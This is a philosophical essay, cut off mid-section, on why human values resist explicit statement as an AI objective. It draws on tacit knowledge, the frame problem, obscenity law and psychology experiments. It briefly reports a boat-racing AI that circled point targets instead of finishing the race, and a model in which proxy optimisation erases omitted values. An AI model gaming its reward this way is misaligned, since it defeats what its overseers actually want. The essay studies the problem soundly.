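# Tacit knowledge and inarticulable values as a limit on stating an AI's objective

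## What does it mean to say that a value cannot be stated?

People often know what they care about without being able to say it. They can tell a kind remark from a cruel one, yet every rule they write to separate the two fails in some cases. This is a problem for artificial intelligence because an AI system needs an objective, meaning whatever its makers train it or tell it to pursue, whether a formula, a written document or a learned score. Three main arguments support the view that much of human value resists explicit statement. The first starts from tacit knowledge, which people show in what they do or judge but have not put, or cannot put, into words. The second starts from the frame problem, originally the problem of stating in logic what an action leaves unchanged, and more broadly the question of how a system can tell what is relevant. The third starts from thick concepts, such as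 cruel or tactful, which both describe and evaluate.

A much-quoted example of the difficulty comes from American law. An Ohio court convicted Nico Jacobellis, a cinema manager, of obscenity for possessing and showing *Les Amants*, a French film with an explicit love scene. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction in *Jacobellis v. Ohio* (1964). Justice Potter Stewart, who agreed with the reversal, thought the Constitution allowed criminal punishment only for "hard-core pornography". He declined to define the phrase and added that "perhaps I could never succeed in intelligibly doing so". But he wrote that he knew hard-core pornography when he saw it, and that this film did not qualify.

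In 1964, Stewart said that he would not define "hard core pornography", and that perhaps he could not. Two years later, in a footnote to his dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Ginzburg v. United States*, he did offer a description, taken from the government's brief. It lists photographs and films of sexual acts "with no pretense of artistic value", comic strips "grossly depicting" the same acts, and booklets describing them "in a bizarre manner". So he could put into words much of what he had left unsaid in 1964. But the list would only partly help a reader who could not already tell the gross from the merely frank. Chief Justice Earl Warren had raised much the same objection in his 1964 dissent, asking who could define "hard core pornography" any more clearly than "obscenity".

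Whether Stewart had a value he could not state depends on what stopped him from stating it and on who was meant to read the statement.

### Why a missing attribute is at risk

An AI's overseer is the person or group who sets its objective and can revise it or stop the system. An attribute is a feature of the world that the overseer cares about, and a proxy is an objective that covers only some of those attributes. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) illustrates these terms with a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about four attributes: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of what users see, and the well-being of the community. Revenue is easy to measure, measuring engagement quality and diversity takes money and effort, and community well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designers include revenue and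 engagement quality in the objective and leave out the other two.

Users have limited attention and the screen has limited space, so the system cannot keep raising all four attributes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell represent this limit by requiring that the squares of the four values add up to no more than 100, and they define the total value to people as the sum of the four. If each attribute has a value of 5, the total value to people is 20 and the proxy, which counts only revenue and engagement quality, is 10. The proxy reaches its maximum of about 14.1 when revenue and engagement quality rise to about 7.1 each and diversity and well-being fall to zero. This reduces the total value to people from 20 to about 14.1.

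The system can bring this about without any hostility to diversity, because diversity uses up a scarce resource that the system could convert into something that raises its score. Early on, the system may find improvements that barely reduce the omitted attributes, and people gain. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example, the total value rises at first, then levels off and falls, whichever two attributes the designers include. They also prove a theorem giving the conditions under which any omission eventually causes an arbitrarily large loss of value. The damage therefore depends on how hard the system pursues its objective, and *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists limits on optimisation power among the remedies that researchers have proposed.

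None of this depends on why the attribute is missing. What the overseer can do about it, though, depends on little else.

### Five conditions that look alike

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare an AI's objective to a contract. They apply economists' explanations for incomplete contracts to AI and conclude that misspecified objectives are routine and largely unavoidable. The parties may fail to think of a circumstance, or drafting another clause may cost more than it is worth. A clause may also be useless because no court could observe or verify the fact it depends on, or because nobody can describe that fact unambiguously. Economists call both of these last two problems "non-contractibility", which is reasonable for a court, since it cannot enforce the clause in either case. An overseer has more reason to distinguish them, because a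 fact that can't be observed calls for better measurement, while one that can't be described calls for clearer wording.

We can set aside the effort of writing a clause, because someone who leaves out a clause she could have written has not reached a limit on what can be said. That leaves five conditions.

1. Nobody has thought of the attribute. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine an order for 100 pounds of peas, for delivery next Tuesday, at $200. The buyer does not mention that the peas must not be rotten, though she would say so at once if anyone asked.
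2. Someone has noticed it but has no name for it. A regular at a café finds the place less pleasant after a refit and cannot say why, until a friend remarks that the new hard floor makes the room echo.
3. It has a name but no measure. Parents want their child to be happy at a new school. They know perfectly well what they mean, but what they can count is attendance and marks.
4. It has a name but no definition in other terms. A manager asks for a tactful letter to a customer, and her colleague knows what to write. Pressed to define "tactful", she reaches for "considerate" or "not too blunt", and applying those takes the same sort of judgement.
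5. No words will convey it at all. Grandchildren trying to recreate a family soup reject one pot after another and then agree on the right one. Talk of salt and thyme does not get a cook who never tasted the original to the same place.

The stock examples of AI objectives going wrong mostly show people leaving out something they could have stated. OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and the system learned to circle the targets that earned points without ever finishing the race. King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and this included his food. The missing conditions, finishing the race and exempting food, are both easy to state afterwards, so these stories are poor evidence that some values cannot be stated. An argument for that claim needs better cases, or a reason to think that the easy additions never come to an end.

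The soup best fits the phrase "cannot be stated", but it is also the hardest case to establish, because having no words for something feels much the same whether the words do not exist or have not been found yet. Before the friend spoke, the café regular was in the same position as the grandchildren. In 1964 Stewart might have seemed to have a standard that could not be put into words, but by 1966 he had half a paragraph describing it. The term "unnamed attribute" covers both situations. It means an attribute that the overseer can recognise but cannot currently articulate, whether or not she ever will.

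### Stated for whom?

To articulate something is to state it well enough that its intended reader can apply it to new cases. The same sentence can therefore be adequate for one reader and nearly useless for another.

A value is hardest to state to a computer program, which can apply a criterion only as an exact procedure. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to predict human judgements of creative work, from stories to mathematical proofs. One criterion they give from software, which a program can count, is the number of automatic tests that a proposed change turns from failing to passing.

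The outsider speaks the language but lacks the evaluative concept, and so needs the criterion in purely non-evaluative terms. An outsider reading Stewart's footnote knows what photographs and sexual acts are but does not understand "grossly".

A value is easiest to state to a reader who already shares the concepts it relies on. For example, Spangher and colleagues suggest judging an academic paper by whether it "compares to appropriate baselines", meaning that it tests its method against the right alternatives. No simple count can settle which baselines are appropriate, but someone who knows the field can apply the criterion to a paper she has never seen. Spangher and colleagues use a language model to score criteria of this kind. They contrast these criteria, and those that a simple count can settle, with qualities such as elegant presentation, which they treat as something a model may have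 to learn from examples rather than from a written criterion.

A patient outsider could carry out by hand any check that a program can run, and a reader who shares the relevant concepts could apply any statement that an outsider can. The reverse does not hold. The claim that a value cannot be stated is therefore modest if it means stated in a form a program can check, stronger if it means a form an outsider can apply, and very strong if it means a form that even a reader who shares the concepts can apply. The three main arguments differ in which of these claims they support.

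| Argument | Reader for whom the statement falls short | Condition it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Frame problem | A program, which has only what its authors wrote down | Nobody has thought of the attribute |
| Thick concepts | An outsider, who needs non-evaluative terms | A name but no definition in other terms |
| Tacit knowledge | Even a reader who shares the concepts | Noticed but unnamed, or beyond words altogether |

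(The wider frame problem, about relevance, reaches further than its row suggests, because a reader may understand every word of an instruction and still have to work out which considerations count in the case at hand.)

The three arguments therefore cannot simply be combined into one stronger argument. A philosopher who shows that "cruel" has no non-evaluative definition has shown that telling an AI to avoid cruelty works only if the AI already knows what cruelty is. This does not rule out giving the instruction. None of the three arguments is about the child at the new school, whose parents can name happiness but not measure it. That is a serious practical problem for anyone who wants to train a system on numbers, and it would remain one even if every value had a perfect definition.

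*Claude's Constitution* (2026), which Anthropic uses to train its model Claude, generally favours good values and judgement over strict rules, and by good values it does not mean a fixed set of correct ones. Its central aim is for Claude to be a "good, wise, and virtuous agent", a phrase that no program could execute and that a reader without human concepts could not apply. In a passage that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude's Constitutional Structure*, Anthropic explains that it chose its words with Claude as the primary audience, and that it expects Claude to reason with human concepts by default because so much of its training was on human text. If that expectation is right, the argument from thick concepts loses most of its force against this kind of objective, but the argument from tacit knowledge still applies, because people cannot write down what they cannot put into words, whoever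 the reader is.

A writer who assumes that readers share the relevant concepts leaves them to work out part of the meaning. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025), a review of 172 research papers, criticizes AI guidelines for too often describing values in vague language. Developers then have to interpret the values themselves, and may do so inconsistently.

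American obscenity law developed similarly. In 1973 five justices finally agreed on a written test with several parts, which UMKC's *Regulation of Obscenity*, a law-school teaching page, summarises. Under one part, jurors use their community's values to decide whether a work is patently offensive. This states a standard that jurors can apply, though jurors in California and Mississippi may apply it differently.

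### Articulation and recognition

People recognise something when they can tell, on seeing a case, that it is better, worse or lacking something, whether or not they can say why. Much of modern AI training relies on this ability. Developers collect people's judgements of particular outputs and use them to train a second model, called a reward model, to score outputs as those people would. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, describes approaches that give an AI examples of good conduct instead of principles, on the grounds that "we know it when we see it". He points out that somebody must still decide whose conduct to use as examples and whose to exclude. An overseer who relies on recognition therefore still has to choose values, even though she doesn't have to write them down.

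A person can have either ability without the other. Stewart could recognise what he did not put into words, and a student can recite the definition of a valid argument but fail to spot a fallacy.

Recognition and statement also differ in timing, since recognition needs a case to look at and a statement can guide action before any case arises. The U.S. Supreme Court had to rely on recognition alone when its justices could not agree on a test for obscenity. From 1967, they reversed convictions whenever at least five of them, each applying a separate standard, thought the material was not obscene. They disposed of 31 cases this way. In a dissent in *Paris Adult Theatre I v. Slaton* (1973), which Stewart joined, Justice William Brennan wrote that the practice had settled each dispute between the parties but offered "only the most obscure guidance" to legislatures, other courts and people deciding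 how to act. A cinema manager could learn how the justices would judge a film only by having them review it.

An AI system may act many times between its overseer's checks, so she has the cinema manager's problem as well as the judge's. She needs to be able to tell the system what to do before she sees the results, and to put things right afterwards. One question is how much of what people value cannot be stated, and to which reader. Another is whether, when a value cannot be stated, the overseer can correct the system just by recognising a bad result, even if she cannot name what is missing from the objective. An answer to one does not settle the other. Someone might think that much of what people value cannot be put into words, yet not worry much because they expect overseers to see the damage and undo it. Others might think that nearly everything could be stated in principle, but worry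 a good deal because people will not have stated it in time and may not notice what they are losing.

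## What do people know that they cannot say?

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, developed the argument from tacit knowledge in *Personal Knowledge* (1958) and summarized it in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) as "we can know more than we can tell". His main subject was science, where he thought that no rules could explain how a researcher finds a good idea or decides that a theory has failed. Most of his examples are more ordinary abilities, such as riding a bicycle, reading an X-ray or picking out a friend's face in a crowd, which people have without being able to explain how they do it. None of these abilities is a value, so even if the argument holds for skills, it may not hold for what people care about.

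### From clues to a whole

Polanyi modelled tacit knowledge on perception. When a woman moves her hand in front of her face, its image keeps changing in size, shape and colour, yet she sees one unchanging hand. In *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, Polanyi (1966) explains this by clues from the edge of her vision, her eye muscles and her inner ear. She relies on these clues to see the hand without attending to them or, as he puts it, she attends from them to the hand. He thought that every skill has this structure. Someone hammering in a nail watches the nail, and feels the handle against her palm only as a means of hitting it.

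She could not list the clues afterwards, partly because she cannot feel some of them at all. She could notice others, but they stop working as clues once she attends to them. A pianist who concentrates on her fingers may seize up. Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, suggests repeating the word "table" twenty times while listening to the sound, until it loses its meaning. Even a complete list would leave out how the clues combine. Tsoukas (2002), in *Do we really understand tacit knowledge?*, gives Polanyi's example of the anatomy student, who may know every bone, artery and nerve by name without knowing how they fit together inside the body.

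These obstacles are less permanent than they sound. An investigator with instruments can detect a muscle movement that the person making it cannot feel. The pianist recovers as soon as she thinks about the music again, and Polanyi himself says that taking a performance apart can deepen our understanding of it, provided we put it back together. The remaining obstacle is saying how the clues combine, and people can sometimes do that too.

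He gives the example of cycling. To stay upright, a cyclist tipping over by an angle α at speed v must steer into a curve whose radius is proportional to v²/α. With gravity included, the radius is roughly v²/(g tan α), where g is about 9.8 metres per second squared, so a rider who leans 6 degrees at 5 metres per second needs a curve with a radius of about 24 metres. Nobody learns to cycle this way, because nobody can do the calculation in time. But the formula does state part of what riders do, and the sociologist Harry Collins has remarked that a robot with much faster reactions might be able to ride by using it, even though human learners cannot.

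Faces are better evidence for Polanyi's claim. We can recognise a friend at a glance, but almost any description of her would also fit millions of strangers. British police of his day assembled likenesses from a file of 550 slides of eyes, lips, chins and so on, and even then the likeness was only one clue among others. Polanyi also tells how Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who spied for the Soviet Union, hesitated over photographs of a suspected accomplice and recognised the man only when he saw a film of him walking.

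Preston (2022) argues that Polanyi's theory works better for some of the problems he discussed than for others, and that he was wrong to think they all share a common pattern. If that is right, what is true of knowing how to ride a bicycle may not be true of recognizing a face, let alone of knowing what kindness is.

### Does every rule need another rule?

Polanyi also used an argument about rules to conclude that "a wholly explicit knowledge is unthinkable". As Tsoukas explains, someone with a perfectly accurate map still has to find where she is on it, find where she wants to go, and match the route to the streets and buildings around her. If we wrote her instructions for reading maps, she would have to match those to the map and the street too. If using a rule always required a further rule, she could never set off. People do find their way, so at some point they must apply a rule without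 consulting another one.

Gascoigne and Thornton, in *Knowing how and knowing that*, find versions of this regress in the work of two other philosophers, Gilbert Ryle and Martin Heidegger. Allen (2019), in *The Tacit Dimensions of Normative Rules*, applies Polanyi's ideas to rules about what people ought to do, and holds that nobody can make fully explicit how people create, apply and modify such rules.

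I think most readers will agree that the regress argument is sound, but people often take it to prove too much. It shows that something goes unstated on every occasion, not that there is some particular thing nobody can ever state. Similarly, when a family photographs itself, someone always has to hold the camera, but it can be a different person each time.

Collins draws a similarly modest lesson. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to two reviewers, he complains that Polanyi "always has to mystify things". He would replace the claim about unthinkable knowledge with a plainer one, that marks on paper and other patterned objects mean nothing until somebody interprets them. This implies that a written statement of an AI's objective works only if its reader can interpret it. That is a real limit on what writing can do by itself, but it applies equally to all written instructions, even a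 simple recipe.

Two objections to Polanyi are that scientists can discover how a skill works and that teachers can pass it on. Polanyi answers that the cyclist knew how to balance before any scientist studied her, and that a successful pupil has discovered for himself something his teacher could not tell him. The answer about the cyclist is fair, but it means that knowledge is tacit only at a particular time, because someone may later find a way to describe it.

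### Unsaid, or unsayable?

Collins came to the subject in the 1970s, when he visited six of the seven British laboratories that were trying to build a new design of gas laser, which American laboratories already had working. No scientist succeeded from written sources alone. For example, the laser needed a short electrical lead, and builders who copied an existing laser gave theirs one without knowing that the length mattered.

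In his book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, Collins divides tacit knowledge into three kinds, according to what stands in the way of stating it.

- **Relational** tacit knowledge is what people could tell each other but haven't. They may be keeping a secret, or it may not occur to them that the other person needs to know.
- **Somatic** tacit knowledge depends on the human body and brain, as balancing on a bicycle does. The rider cannot explain it, but scientists can in principle.
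- **Collective** tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and people pick it up by living in that society. Collins sees no way to make it explicit.

Collins's account leaves open that all three kinds of tacit knowledge could be put into words. He holds that relational and somatic knowledge could be stated but have not been. He says that we cannot state collective knowledge "as far as we can foresee", but adds that some genius may explain it tomorrow.

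Collins's examples of collective tacit knowledge bear closely on values, because in each the technique is easier to state than the standard. Engineers can mechanise much of what a master baker does, but Collins thinks they cannot mechanise the judgement of how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable. A martial artist could win by hitting his opponent over the head with a baseball bat, but the community of martial artists decides which moves are right, and that would not be one of them.

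Tim Thornton objects in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* that Collins classifies tasks rather than knowledge. On Collins's account, a human rider's knowledge becomes less tacit if engineers build a robot that cycles by formula, even though nothing about her has changed. The objection seems right about the rider's mind, but Collins's question is more useful for someone writing an objective. That person needs a statement that works, whether they thought of it themselves or an engineer found it by watching them.

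According to the review of *Tacit Knowledge* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Gascoigne and Thornton hold that nobody can put tacit knowledge into general, context-free terms, but that people can articulate it fully in context. For example, a baker with her hands in the dough can tell an apprentice to stop "when it feels like this." Her instruction is definite, but he has to be there to feel the dough.

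### What turns up when someone looks

Polanyi said that the skill students acquire in identifying rocks, plants and diseases "cannot be put into words, nor even conveyed by pictures". Sorting newly hatched chicks by sex looked like a perfect example. Hatcheries want to separate the females early, and the visible difference is a bump the size of a pinhead. *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002) reports that experts often claim they just see a male or a female and have no idea how they decide.

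Biederman and Shiffrar (1987) tested this in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*. Biederman, a psychologist of perception, had puzzled over a published set of 18 pictures on and off for almost twenty years without finding what distinguished the sexes. He and Shiffrar then watched and interviewed Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years, and asked him to circle the part of each picture that mattered. Once they knew where to look, they saw a simple contrast, with the bump convex in males and flat or concave in females.

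They put this on one sheet with sketches, comparing the male bump to a ball or a watermelon and the pointed female one to an upside-down pine tree. Students and faculty members with no experience scored 60.5% on the 18 pictures before reading the sheet and 84% after about a minute with it. A group that took the test twice without instruction went from 59% to 54%. Five professional sexers, with an average of 24 years in the job, scored 72%. After instruction, the novices' mistakes were also more like the experts'. The correlation between the two groups' accuracy on each picture rose from 0.21 to 0.82.

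So the core of a skill famous for being hard to put into words could be explained on a sheet of paper. Some of the professionals had already been calling males "round" and females "pointy", though none recalled seeing a simple diagram in training.

But the sheet did not replace the apprenticeship. The pictures over-represented rare and difficult types, and the professionals were used to live birds, which they can squeeze gently to make the shape clearer. They reported accuracies above 99% on the job, and said they reached 95% in two or three months and spent the following years learning the rare types. Biederman and Shiffrar thought it highly unlikely that their trainees could match professionals in a hatchery. One hatchery in the 1960s paid a cent for each correct bird and charged 35 cents for each mistake, so a sexer had to be right more than 97% of the time to earn anything. Weighted by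 how common each type is, the instructed novices' score comes to about 90%, so they would have owed the hatchery money even though the sheet's simple rule had taught them most of the skill.

Psychologists can also study an expert's judgements instead of her explanations. They give her many cases described by the same few numbers, record her judgements, and fit a weighted sum of the numbers that predicts them. In *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970), Lewis Goldberg did this with 29 clinical psychologists who had judged from personality-test scores whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic. The clinicians' judgements correlated 0.28 on average with the patients' actual diagnoses. The weighted sums fitted to those judgements correlated 0.31, presumably because they weren't affected by fatigue or distraction. Robyn Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*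 (1979), reported that giving every score equal weight did better still, at 0.34.

The experts' own accounts of their weighting were less accurate. In a 1971 review of such research, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein found that judges overestimate how much they use minor cues and underestimate how much they rely on a few major ones. An expert asked for her criteria may therefore give a long, subtle list when a short, crude one would predict her judgements better. But Barbara Reilly and Michael Doherty (1989) found that students could often pick out the weights fitted to their own judgements from an array that included other people's, so they recognised a description of their values better than they could have written one.

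A weighted sum may predict a judge's decisions without resembling her thinking, and it needs someone to supply the numbers. In a 1972 study by Hillel Einhorn, pathologists examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, rated a set of features in each, and then rated overall severity. Their overall ratings were virtually useless for predicting how long the patients survived, but a formula that combined their feature ratings did predict it. The pathologists could see things in a slide that no formula of the time could detect, but they were bad at weighing them, which is the part that feels most like expert judgement.

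### The trouble with interviewing experts

The builders of expert systems had a harder time. These programs, fashionable in the 1980s, stored a specialist's knowledge as if–then rules that engineers got by interviewing her. Edward Feigenbaum, one of the field's founders, and Pamela McCorduck describe a typical interview in *The Fifth Generation* (1983). The specialist states a rule, the engineer raises a case that breaks it, and the specialist replies that with enough experience one sees that the rule isn't really true. Before long her knowledge starts to look like thousands of special cases.

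Some of the knowledge that such interviews miss is only what Collins calls relational. In *Correctness, confidence, and context*, Shaw (2026) recalls visiting a chemical company that had brought the data from its whole plant into one control room and found that it had less control than it expected. Experienced operators had been anticipating problems from a new smell or a change of sound as they walked around the plant, and they no longer made those walks. An engineer could have written "check for a whiff of oil" on a list if anyone had known to ask.

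Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, argues that expertise cannot be fully written down as rules because of its structure, rather than because it contains too many details, as people usually say. His example is Cook Ding, the butcher in a Chinese parable some 2,300 years old. Ding's best wrist angle at any moment depends on the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade has gone, which depends on the force he has just used, which depends on the wrist angle before that. No list of if–then rules, however long, could capture variables that all depend on each other continuously. On Cheng's account, this is why expert systems captured only the shallowest layer of what experts know, and why large language models, which store what they learn in billions of interacting numbers, do so much better.

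I don't think this establishes that such knowledge is impossible to state. The cyclist's lean, speed and steering also depend on each other continuously, and Polanyi wrote down their relation in one line. Cheng counts mathematical formulas among the "discrete" tools that always lose something, but a formula that loses something can still be good enough to ride by. His formal argument also has a gap. It concludes that no set of readable rules could match a language model from the premise that expert systems were weaker, but that history only shows that the rules people managed to write down were weaker. Those rules sometimes did at least as well as the experts. In 1979, outside specialists rated advice on ten meningitis cases. They found 65% of the recommendations from MYCIN, a rule-based program built at Stanford, acceptable, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for individual members of the Stanford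 faculty.

A narrower point supports Cheng. Scoring criteria separately and adding up the scores will go wrong wherever the value of one feature depends on the others. Bluntness, for example, may be a virtue in a surgeon's handover note but a fault in a letter of condolence. Weighted sums did well in Goldberg's and Dawes's cases partly because a higher score on a given measure was always evidence for the same conclusion. The history of expert systems cannot settle how many human values behave like those scores and how many depend on context, like the movements of Cook Ding's wrist.

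### Reasons that people give

Values may also be hard to state, even though people argue about them all the time. Lowney's *From Science to Morality* applies Polanyi's view to ethics. It argues that a beginner uses the moral law as a procedure to follow, whereas for someone morally accomplished it is an incomplete statement of how she already lives. Several famous experiments also suggest that people are bad at reporting what moves them.

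*Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, collects many cases in which people failed to identify what had influenced their judgements. In one, 52 shoppers examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was the best quality. They chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. When asked why, none mentioned its position, and virtually all denied that it mattered when the interviewer suggested it. In another, students memorised word pairs, some of them chosen to bring a particular answer to mind later, as "ocean–moon" was meant to do for the detergent Tide. Across all such pairs, memorising them doubled the share of target answers, from 10% to 20%. Students explained their answers in other ways, for instance that Tide was well known or that they liked the box. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people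 asked for the causes of their judgements often supply a plausible theory, much as an outsider would.

Ben Newell and David Shanks (2014) have since offered a more charitable reading of the stocking study. If shoppers looked from left to right and preferred each new pair whenever it was no worse than the one before, they would end up choosing the pair on the right. They would still have been comparing quality, so their explanation would be incomplete but not invented.

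That reading does not explain the experiments on "choice blindness" by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues. In 2005 they asked 120 people to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, and on some trials used sleight of hand to give them the face they had rejected. People noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. When they didn't notice, they gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made. In 2012 Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg gave people a survey of moral opinions and secretly reversed two of each person's answers. About 69% missed at least one reversal, and many argued fluently for the opposite of what they had just said. This also casts doubt on relying on people to recognise values they cannot state, since these people failed to recognise that their own stated opinions had been changed.

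Giving reasons for a judgement can also change it. In *Thinking Too Much* (1991), Wilson and Jonathan Schooler asked 49 students to taste and rate five strawberry jams that trained tasters at *Consumer Reports* had ranked 1st, 11th, 24th, 32nd and 44th. Students who just gave ratings agreed fairly well with the experts, with an average correlation of 0.55. The average correlation was 0.11 for students who first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam. Wilson and Schooler argue that people write down the reasons that are easiest to put into words, which may not be the ones that matter to them, and then adjust their liking to match what they wrote.

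The study is small, and "worse" here means further from the experts, so a student who really prefers the 44th jam is not making a mistake. In 1993, Wilson and other colleagues met this objection by using students' own satisfaction as the standard. They let students choose a poster to take home. Those who had analysed their reasons were more likely than the others to pick a humorous poster over an art print, and some weeks later they were less satisfied with their choice.

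The nearest thing to a large replication tested memory for faces, Polanyi's favourite case. In 1990 Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler showed people a film of a bank robbery and found that those who then described the robber in words were about 25 percentage points less likely to identify him. When dozens of laboratories repeated the experiment for a 2014 report, the effect was 16 points if people wrote the description twenty minutes after the film, and only 4 points if they wrote it straight away. So the effect is real, but smaller than in the original study and sensitive to timing. It is good evidence for Polanyi's claim that attending to the parts can interfere with recognising the whole.

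### Verdicts without reasons

Jonathan Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy interviewed some thirty students about their moral judgements for *Moral Dumbfounding* (2000), a much-cited manuscript that never appeared in a journal. In the best-known story they used, Julie and Mark, an adult brother and sister, sleep together once on holiday. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Only about a fifth of the students thought this was all right. When the others mentioned inbreeding or emotional damage, the interviewer reminded them that the story ruled it out. Many gave up one reason after another and still judged the act wrong, saying that they couldn't explain why but just knew.

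Edward Royzman, Kwanwoo Kim and Robert Leeman replied in *The Curious Tale of Julie and Mark* (2015) that these people had good reasons, which the experimenters had refused to count. Many readers do not believe that sex between siblings would do no harm, whatever the story stipulates. Others think that breaking such a norm is wrong in itself. Once Royzman and his colleagues took account of these views, they found only one person out of 53 who was truly dumbfounded.

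Cillian McHugh and colleagues reproduced the effect in interviews in 2017, but at modest rates. People admitted to having no reason in 17% of cases, and in another 9% they asserted their judgement without supporting it. In a computer version that offered "I have no reason" as an answer, 20% of college students and 16% of an online sample chose it. In 2020 they challenged Royzman's way of counting. They argued that ticking a reason on a list does not show that the judgement was based on it, and they found that few participants both volunteered the harm reason and applied it consistently to other cases. Dumbfounding therefore does happen to a minority of people, but the size of that minority depends on what counts as having a reason.

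Even at Haidt's original rates, though, dumbfounding would show that people cannot justify a value, not that they cannot state it. The students' objection, that siblings should not sleep together, is a clear instruction that its intended reader could easily apply to new couples. The missing justification starts to matter when a case arrives that the instruction does not settle, such as siblings who grew up apart and never knew they were related, because then the reader needs to know what the rule was for.

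An experiment by Fiery Cushman, Liane Young and Marc Hauser (2006) comes closer to an unstated value. Participants judged it worse to harm someone as a means to an end than to cause the same harm as a side effect, but only about a third could give a reason that accounted for the difference between their two verdicts. About four fifths could do so when they had judged a harmful action worse than a harmful omission. Most participants couldn't state the distinction they were applying between means and side effects, though philosophers had been writing about it for centuries.

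### From "how" to "what"

Most of Polanyi's examples concern people who cannot explain how they do something, though anyone can say what they are trying to do. A cyclist is trying to stay upright. A chick sexer is trying to separate the females from the males, and if two sexers disagree, someone can cut the bird open and look. An overseer who wanted an AI to do either job could state the goal, score the results and let the system find its own method, without putting the skill into words. Tacit knowledge of this sort therefore places no limit on stating an objective.

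Tacit knowledge limits what people can say about their goals when there is nothing independent to check their judgments against. People's recognition of an acceptable loaf, a tactful letter or the family soup is itself the standard, or as near to one as anyone has. Someone may write a rule that agrees with every verdict so far, but the only way to check it on a new case is to ask for another verdict. In such cases, a person who cannot explain how she judges also cannot fully say what she wants. Shaw describes software clients in this position, who have expectations they never thought to mention and values so deeply rooted in their culture that they are not aware of holding them.

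This evidence supports a weaker conclusion than Polanyi's. When investigators looked for the missing knowledge, they often found a large part of it, and it was often simple, such as a convex bump, a few heavily weighted scores, or a distinction between means and side effects. They tended to find it by studying which cases people accepted and rejected, or by asking an expert to point, rather than by asking for a theory. Some knowledge usually remained undescribed, as with the rare chicks, and the articulability gap is meant to measure that remainder for human preferences. But a remainder after one attempt at description does not prove that every attempt must leave one.

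Polanyi worried mainly about what people leave out when they describe what they know. The experiments with shoppers and jam tasters show that people can also put in things that don't belong. An overseer who writes down her criteria may list attributes that sound sensible but had little to do with her judgements, and an AI will pursue those as diligently as the real ones. She may then come to judge by her own list, as the jam tasters apparently did, and lose the standard she would have needed to notice the mistake. It would be safer for her to judge many cases and keep her verdicts before writing down what she thinks she was looking for.

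## Does the frame problem show that an objective can never say enough?

An overseer who writes down what she cares about will leave out much that she could easily have said, because it seems too obvious to mention. Researchers who tried to describe the world in formal logic met this difficulty early. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named it the frame problem in 1969, and philosophers have since used the name for a broader and harder problem.

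### Saying what stays the same

McCarthy and Hayes wanted a program that could prove a plan would work. In one of their examples, the plan was to look up a person's number in a phone book and then dial it. They could not prove that the call would go through, because nothing in their premises implied that the caller still had a telephone after looking up the number. They had to add that as an extra premise.

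The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives a smaller example. Suppose a program has one rule that painting an object changes its colour and another that moving it changes its position. Someone paints a red chair blue in the house and then moves it to the garden. The program can deduce that the chair is in the garden but not that it is blue, because neither rule excludes the possibility that moving a chair changes its colour. Two further rules, called frame axioms, would fix this by specifying that moving an object doesn't change its colour and that painting it doesn't change its position. But almost every pairing of an action with a property needs a frame axiom, so the number of axioms soon becomes unmanageable.

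People seem to manage with one general assumption, that an action leaves a thing unchanged unless there is reason to think otherwise. Classical logic cannot express this, because adding a premise never removes a conclusion. Researchers therefore developed logics in which it can, but these could also give unexpected results. In 1987 Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott described a case in which someone loads a gun, waits, and fires it at a turkey called Fred. A logic that assumes as few changes as possible allows the outcome in which Fred dies, but it equally allows one in which the gun becomes unloaded during the wait and Fred survives.

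In 1991, Ray Reiter published a neater method that uses one rule for each property to cover every action. The chair is blue after an action if and only if the action was painting it blue, or it was already blue and the action was not painting it another colour. From this rule, the program can deduce that opening a door or electing a prime minister does not change the chair's colour. Soutchanski (2025) compares the totals in *Introduction to Situation Calculus*. With A actions and F true-or-false properties, there are about 2 × A × F explicit frame axioms, because for each action every property needs one axiom for staying true and one for staying false. Reiter's method needs about A + F rules, one for each property and one for each action to state when that action is possible. For 100 actions and 100 properties, that is 200 rules instead of 20,000.

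The saving depends on assuming that the author has listed every way in which each property can change. In *Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, Brachman and Levesque (2003) give a rule that an object is broken after an action if it was fragile and the action was dropping it, if a bomb exploded beside it, or if it was already broken and the action was not repairing it. A program can deduce that talking on the phone breaks nothing. It would deduce the same about hitting a vase with a hammer, because the rule does not include hammering. Reiter called his method "a simple solution (sometimes)" in his title, and as Soutchanski explains, it does not cover hidden indirect effects, chance outcomes or continuous change.

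McCarthy (1985) nevertheless considered the original problem essentially solved and proposed that people find another name for the broader one, but they kept the old name.

### Knowing what is relevant

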